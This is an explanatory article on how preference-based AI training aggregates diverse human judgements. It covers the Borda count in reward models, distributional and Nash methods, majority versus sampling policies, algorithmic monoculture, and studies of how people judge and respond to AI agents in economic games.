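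Sorensen and colleagues propose benchmarks that score a model by its value to each juror and combine the scores with an explicit formula. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to every juror, and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both answers have the same average, but a formula that multiplies the values, or uses only the lowest one, gives the first answer a higher score.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

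Ordinary preference training also combines people's judgements by a rule, though developers rarely choose that rule deliberately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons ranks answers by the Borda count. This voting rule scores an answer by the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

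Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a slight change in the reward of answer y, written r_y, no longer improves the predictions. This requires

average share of people who prefer y to z = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_y − r_z)))

where both averages are over the answers z in the comparison set. The right-hand side rises with r_y, so an answer that wins more comparisons on average gets a higher reward.

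In a hypothetical choice between a refund and a polite refusal, the refund wins 60 to 40. A second, more bluntly worded refusal is then added. Sixty percent of people rank the refund first, the polite refusal second and the blunt one last. The other 40% rank the polite refusal first, the blunt one second and the refund last.

| Answer | Preferred to refund | Preferred to polite refusal | Preferred to blunt refusal | Borda score |
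|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Polite refusal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blunt refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The polite refusal now wins, although 60% of people prefer a refund to either refusal. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. The fitted reward model would predict that about 58% of people prefer the polite refusal to the refund, when only 40% do. Further training then makes the AI more likely to choose the wrong answer.

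The Borda count can also favour a real compromise that few people strongly object to. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones. The polite refusal wins only because the set contains a worse version of it, not because it is a compromise. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates are common when language models generate the candidates, and describe a method that gives crowded groups of similar answers less weight.

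Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked the polite refusal last, its score would drop to 40% and the refund would win.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models have to generalize from limited data, which can cause other errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a result in which a simple reward model scores one answer higher even though every rater prefers the other.

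### Learning how much raters disagree

Pooled comparisons also don't measure how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information makes an answer 1 point worse for 80% of users and 20 points better for the other 20%. The average benefit is 3.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons would go against including it.

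Their alternative estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one. In one version, each answer has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and

share who prefer A to B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ indicates that raters disagree about the answer or judge it by different standards.

The researchers tested the method on comparisons in which half the judgements were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. The data did not label which were which, but the method detected the mixture. The researchers then ranked answers by the low end of their estimated score ranges, which penalizes disputed answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The best version of the new method did so for 13%, while its accuracy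 at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

Avoiding disputed answers makes sense when some raters judge them dangerous. The same rule would be hardly pluralistic if applied to ordinary differences in values, because it would favour whichever answers offend the fewest people. Estimating disagreement therefore doesn't settle how a model should respond to it.

Pluralistic alignment also requires suitable data. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per rater, an indifferent population looks the same as one split between two strongly opposed camps. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to distinguish them.

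### Other voting rules

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should openly choose a rule for combining people's preferences, with help from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. In the paper's example, 23 people rank answers A, B and C. The Borda count, which gives answers points according to their rank, selects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the answer with the fewest first places, selects A. Ranked pairs, which compares answers two at a time and discards the narrowest win if each answer beats one and loses to the other, selects B.

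Conitzer and colleagues also consider rules that select several answers, which a model could present as a list, and rules that assign a probability to each answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a recent method of the second kind, Nash learning from human feedback. In its simplest form, it looks for a random mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head votes.

For the 23 voters, this mix is 27% A, 64% B and 9% C, although 35% rank A first, 39% rank B first and 26% rank C first. In the coat example, the refund beats both refusals, so the mix is 100% refund. This corrects the Borda count's mistake but gives the 40% no share. The method randomizes only when no answer beats all the others, so it does not achieve distributional pluralism.

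Halpern and colleagues describe another recent method that does preserve the split among raters. It fits several reward models whose combined preferences match the raters', so in the coat dilemma, models with 60% of the total weight would give the refund the higher score. A system could then show an answer from each model, choose the answer closest to the user's stated views, or pick one at random. These three options correspond roughly to the Overton, steerable and distributional aims, respectively.

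### Who decides what is reasonable?

Sorensen and colleagues consider an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety. The definition sets no minimum share of the population, so someone must decide whether the reply should include a view held by 5% of people.

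Through training, developers already influence which political views a model will express. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) tested which positions models would argue for when asked. Most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that combined right-wing economics with social liberalism. Many would argue for views further to the liberal left than their defaults.

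A cautious, centrist reply can sound neutral and still leave out views that many people hold. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that models' political neutrality had a moderate negative correlation with their coverage of different views. But including more views risks false balance, where a reply makes a weak position look as well supported as a strong one.

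Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, suggest starting with the groups that have a legitimate stake in a decision, such as those whose welfare, rights or responsibilities it materially affects. When these groups persistently disagree, the system could present several positions, adapt to the context or involve the groups in the decision. In a pilot with 91 invented prompts, only 13.7% of responses from four models fully met the researchers' standard for handling conflict, disagreement or missing information. The approach identifies which groups should be heard, but not how much weight each should get.

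### Should popular errors get a share?

Under distributional pluralism, a model repeats mistakes as often as people make them. Sorensen and colleagues recognize that a model would give a harmful opinion more often if more people held it, and suggest allowing only reasonable answers. But under their definitions, a mistake that many people make can count as reasonable, and one that nearly everyone makes can even count as correct, because an overwhelming majority agrees with it.

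In Toubia and colleagues' survey, about 45% of people twice refused a vaccine that was less deadly than the flu it prevented. A simulation of the public should reproduce those refusals, but a medical advice model that recommended refusal at the same rate would steer about 45% of users towards the greater risk.

But some of those people may have understood the numbers and still preferred not to risk death through their own action. That is a moral view, and removing it as an error would impose a different one. Developers could identify who had misunderstood the numbers by explaining the risks, asking again, and seeing who changed their answer. Those who still refused would have a stronger claim to be represented.

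## When a model acts or advises, should it follow the majority or reflect the spread?

When a decision mainly affects the user, their own preferences are usually a better guide than the majority's choice or a random draw from everyone's choices. If a model knows nothing about the user and can't ask, the majority's choice is a reasonable fallback. The case for reflecting the spread is strongest when one model influences so many people that its mistakes could add up.

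### Ten thousand users with the same dilemma

Suppose 10,000 people bring a model the same dilemma, and on reflection 60% of them would prefer option A and 40% would prefer B. The model could always recommend A, choose at random with a 60% chance of recommending A and a 40% chance of recommending B, follow each user's own preference, or recommend whatever is right regardless of how many people prefer it.

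| Policy | Users told A | Users told B | Users told the option they prefer | Same answer if asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 10,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 100% |
| Sample from the population | about 6,000 | about 4,000 | about 5,200 | 52% |
| Follow each user | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Recommend what is right | 10,000 or 0 | 0 or 10,000 | 6,000 or 4,000 | 100% |

When a user asks twice, the sampling model gives two different answers 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. It also matches fewer users' preferences than the majority policy, because it recommends B to about 2,400 people who prefer A, and A to another 2,400 who prefer B. A developer could make one draw for each user and keep it, so that nobody gets two different answers. But two users with identical cases would still get different advice 48% of the time.

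Suppose 30% of users do whatever the model recommends and the rest follow their own preference. The majority policy then changes 1,200 decisions, raising the number who choose A from 6,000 to 7,200. Sampling changes more decisions, about 1,440, but it moves similar numbers of people in each direction, so it preserves the population's spread and about 6,000 still choose A.

Following each user's preference produces the same 60/40 split without any randomness. A model's recommendations can therefore match the human distribution either because the model serves each person well or because it chooses at random.

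### The case for the majority

When a model has no information about a user, the majority's choice is most likely to suit them. Following the majority can also be defended on democratic grounds. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats majority rule as a major democratic property and criticizes standard preference training for violating it. Its proposed method can randomize when no option beats all the others, but when there are only two options, it always picks the one the majority prefers.

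A third argument applies to questions with a right answer. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if each member of a large group is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the majority is almost certain to be right. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. However, people share biases and sources of information, so their errors are rarely independent. The theorem also doesn't apply if people disagree because they want different things.

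A majority can also be wrong about what is best for a group, because a vote doesn't measure how much each person cares. In the Pell Grant example, most users would have voted against information that was very valuable to a few.

### Sampling as a random dictatorship

A model that samples its recommendations from the population's choices works like random dictatorship, a voting method that Gibbard (1977) describes in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. Everyone submits a ballot, someone draws one at random, and its first choice wins. The model makes a new draw for each request.

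Under this method, each view gets its share of decisions. A 40% minority gets its way 40% of the time, while under majority rule it never does. The method is also strategy-proof, which means nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. A person's ballot matters only if it is drawn from the hat, and then an honest ballot gives them their favourite option. The Borda count, by contrast, can reward people who misreport how they rank the options.

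Gibbard proved that when there are at least three options, any strategy-proof method that never picks an option everyone ranks below some other option must be a random dictatorship, possibly with unequal chances for different voters. He saw this as bad news and called such methods "unattractive". When there are only two options, majority voting is also strategy-proof, so encouraging honest votes is no reason to prefer sampling in the 60/40 dilemma.

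One reason is that random dictatorship never chooses a compromise that is nobody's first choice. In the dilemma about the late coat, suppose 60% of people value a full refund at 10 points and a refusal at 0, the other 40% value a refusal at 10 and a full refund at 0, and everyone values a partial refund at 8. Random dictatorship gives the first group 6 points on average and the second group 4, while a partial refund gives everyone 8.

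The guarantees also depend on everyone ranking the options without ties. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of the method stays both efficient and strategy-proof once people can be indifferent between options. In everyday dilemmas, many users probably are.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) apply random dictatorship to AI in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that a person's preferences depend on a weighted sum of an option's features. A developer could build a separate model for each person and pick one at random for each request. But the paper proves that a single model that chooses options with suitable probabilities can give each person the same average benefit as that method, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

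They also prove that the loss compared with the best possible total benefit has no upper limit. The loss is worst when nearly everyone slightly prefers an option that would badly hurt a few people, because a random draw nearly always picks that option. The loss was limited in the four sets of human choices they examined, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

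Another policy is to maximize the total benefit without letting anyone's outcome fall below a set minimum. In the data on chatbot answers, from 2,387 people, this removed the worst outcomes but lowered the average benefit. This policy suits decisions with unequal stakes better than a lottery does, but someone has to measure the stakes and set the minimum.

Random dictatorship also carries out rare, extreme choices. About 5% of dictators in Engel's pooled data gave away all their money. If 10,000 users each let a model divide $100 and it sampled from those data, about 500 would lose the full $100. Only about 25 of those 500 would have given it all away themselves. Developers could exclude extreme options, but they would then be deciding which views get a share of the decisions.

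### One adviser for millions

The strongest reason for some variety in a model's advice is that millions of people may use the same model. If they all follow the same advice, they all make the same choice, and the model's errors don't cancel out as the errors of many independent advisers might. Researchers call the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type "algorithmic monoculture."

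Suppose the 60/40 dilemma has a right answer, and there is a 70% chance that it is A. Among 10,000 users, recommending A to everyone gives the right advice to 7,000 on average, and sampling gives it to 5,400. But recommending A to everyone has a 30% chance of misleading all 10,000, whereas sampling misleads about 6,000 at worst. This protection is worth little if the users are choosing films, but it could be worth a lot if they are investors who might all sell the same asset at once.

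*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that AI could encourage this kind of herding. The paper tests whether models can avoid one another's choices when they have a reason to. People and 16 language models answered open questions, such as naming a city, and sometimes earned a reward for matching a partner's answer or for giving a different one. In these results, each model's partner was a copy of itself.

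| Reward for | Pairs of people who agreed | Pairs of copies that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer | 31% | 72% |
| Different answers | 4% | 27% |

The models' written reasoning often included the right strategy, which was to choose something obscure, but the copies still made the same choice far more often than people did. Raising the temperature made this less frequent, though still more frequent than among people.

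Ballestero and colleagues also give an example of how uniformity can worsen hiring. Two firms each hire a quarter of the applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each firm's AI agent reads either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If the agents read different kinds of document, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the same kind.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think critics have exaggerated the dangers of firms sharing an algorithm. A common objection is that anyone rejected by a shared hiring algorithm will be shut out everywhere. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whether or not firms share an algorithm, and that a runner-up at one firm can get the next firm's job.

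They also point out that a single algorithm can combine many sources of information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates picked the best staff. Separate algorithms came a close second, and a shared algorithm with only one estimate came third. By the same logic, a model that weighs many views before it recommends A could do better than one that samples a view at random. However, collecting all that information in one place may be too expensive.

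Another objection draws on the philosopher John Broome's argument that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of receiving it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job candidates don't have equal claims, since some are better qualified. In the coat dilemma, two customers with identical cases do have equal claims, but the shop can refund both. A lottery is a fair way to share something scarce, but refunds and advice usually aren't scarce, so fairness favours treating like cases alike.

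Consistency also makes a model easier to audit. Suppose an auditor suspects a model recommends refunds more often for one group of customers than for another. If the model always gives the same answer to the same request, one pair of requests that differ only in the customer's group can reveal the problem. If the model samples its answers and recommends refunds for 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the auditor needs nearly 400 requests per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

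According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), Creel and Hellman hold that arbitrariness in hiring is not in itself a legal or moral issue, and are more concerned about one standardized outcome across a whole sector. Their view supports having several different advisers more than it supports having one adviser that contradicts itself.

Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to monoculture is perhaps that it reduces exploration. If everyone sees the same record and chooses the option that has done best so far, a good option with an unlucky start may never get another chance. In their simulations of 1,000 successive choices between two options, groups with separate records identified the better option more reliably than one group with a shared record. A model that recommends restaurants to millions of people could overlook a good restaurant in this way, and occasional random recommendations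 would help correct the mistake.

Markets may correct some uniformity on their own. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studied a freight market in which language models choose the carriers. The models agreed extremely closely at first, but whether they kept agreeing depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded. Ballestero and colleagues also cite a bargaining study by Imas and colleagues that found no evidence that deals made through AI were more alike than deals between people.

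Even where variety helps, matching the human distribution may produce the wrong amount of it. If 10,000 drivers ask which of two equally fast roads to take, the best split is about 50/50, even if 90% of them would have chosen the same road.

### Following the person served

In the 60/40 dilemma, a model that guesses each user's preference has to be right more than 60% of the time to do better than recommending A to everyone. This can be difficult without detailed information. Given only demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted Americans' survey answers barely better than guessing the most common answer for everyone.

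The model can ask the user instead, but people don't always describe their preferences well. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent that relied on people's descriptions of their preferences with one that learned from their choices. For about three quarters of the participants, choices conveyed their preferences at least as well as descriptions did. On average, participants who picked the agent that relied on descriptions expected it to do better, but it did worse.

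A user who asks for advice may not want the model to repeat their own view. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the US and the UK. Each participant then read three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation.

The first adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option but argued from the competing value. The third argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. Participants chose to ask the third adviser for advice most often, 40% of the time.

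Perhaps people want an adviser that understands them but offers another perspective. But the researchers inferred which option participants favoured from the questionnaire, without asking what they would do, so some may already have agreed with the "opposite" advice.

The preference for this adviser weakened when participants imagined using the same advisers for new tasks, and the one that matched both their values and the favoured option became more popular. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time for consultation, but 38% of the time when the AI would act on their behalf. People may therefore welcome disagreement from an adviser but not from an agent that acts for them.

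Other studies also suggest people want to keep control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 scenarios from work and everyday life. In written answers, respondents tended to prefer an AI that does much of the work but leaves oversight, approval or the final decision to them. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 44% of participants preferred an AI adviser and 19% preferred an AI that negotiated for them, although the negotiating AI produced the largest gains. The instructions gave participants no information about how well the AI performed, so some of this reluctance may have been reasonable caution.

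These preferences fit poorly with sampling, because a user who wants to approve a decision needs reasons to evaluate, and a random draw is not a reason to choose one option over another. When opinion on a dilemma is evenly divided, an adviser can say so, explain both sides and help the user choose. An agent can ask before it acts if the stakes justify the interruption.

### Aiming at what is right

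Following the user is hard to defend if the user is mistaken about the facts. Someone who asks how much of a medicine to take wants the correct dose, not the dose that most people take or the one they had in mind. People often seek advice because they want to do better than they would on their own. This is the strongest argument for aiming at what is right, regardless of what people do.

The same reasoning is much weaker for a choice between a promotion and time with one's children. No test can show that a model has the right answer, and a developer who trains it to recommend one option imposes that judgement on every user. Its recommendations look the same as those of a model that always follows the majority, or always follows a minority.

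Many decisions involve both facts and values. A model can correct a user's mistake about the risks of a vaccine and still let the user decide which risks to accept. That approach doesn't settle what an agent should do when its decision affects someone else. In the dictator game, for example, following the user's wishes could mean giving the recipient nothing.

### What people do and what they approve of

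In the dictator game, a model that aims to match people could copy either what they do or their norms, meaning what they consider appropriate. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) measured norms for human and AI dictators. In the study, 1,153 people in the UK saw all 11 ways to divide £10 in whole pounds. About half read that a person had made the decision, and the rest read that a language model had made it on a person's behalf.

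Participants rated how socially appropriate each split was, and could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating. So the ratings reflect what participants believed others approve of, which may differ from their own opinions.

The equal split got the highest average rating for both kinds of dictator. This contrasts sharply with conduct in Engel's data.

| Target in the dictator game | What a model would do with $100 |
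|---|---|
| Most common conduct | Keep everything |
| Average conduct | Give about $28 |
| Spread of conduct | Give nothing in about 36% of games, half in 17% and everything in 5% |
| Highest-rated norm | Give $50 |

GPT-4 split the money equally every time, which matched the norm but not what people most commonly did. A model found to be "more generous than people" may therefore be doing what people approve of more reliably than they do. People also disagree about the norm, since only about 40% of participants chose the equal split as the most appropriate.

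Participants also judged language models more strictly than people, giving AI dictators lower ratings for eight of the 11 splits, from £0 to £7, including the equal split. The largest difference, 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, was for a gift of £4. An AI agent that copies a slightly selfish human choice may therefore draw more disapproval than a person who makes the same choice.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They rated it no less appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. They also rated it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half when a language model had made the offer. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people object to a model that is too generous with its user's money.

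An equal split avoids both kinds of disapproval, so it is a reasonable default for an agent that divides money between its user and a stranger. But the evidence comes from two Western countries and concerns money that nobody had earned. People may find a smaller gift appropriate if the user worked for the money.

Delegating can also change how people behave. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which people played bargaining games more fairly when they used an agent they had programmed. A record of what users do themselves may therefore be a poor guide to the instructions they would give an agent.

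### How people treat an AI partner

When a model acts for someone, the result also depends on the other side, who may respond differently to an AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games. Sometimes ChatGPT decided for a player's partner, who still received the earnings. The table shows how players behaved when they knew who was deciding.

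| Player's choice | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the partner in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Pick the most common option in the coordination game | 69% | 60% |

In the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In the coordination game, players need to pick the same option. Players also offered about 6% less in the ultimatum game when ChatGPT would respond for their partner. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), estimates that these reactions lowered expected earnings by 6% overall, with losses ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game.

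Players who had the option let ChatGPT decide for them about 40% of the time, and slightly more often when the other player wouldn't find out. When players didn't know whether their partner had delegated, they behaved much as they did towards a person.

Dvorak and colleagues also tested whether it helped to tailor the AI's decisions to the person it was deciding for. Some participants answered seven questions about their personality, such as whether they valued fairness or efficiency more, and ChatGPT used the answers when it decided for them. The other players knew this, but it didn't restore their trust or cooperation. Seven answers describe a person only crudely, and better personalization might work. But players reacted to learning that an AI was deciding, before they saw any of its choices, so even a model that matched human choices perfectly might get less cooperation than a person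 would.
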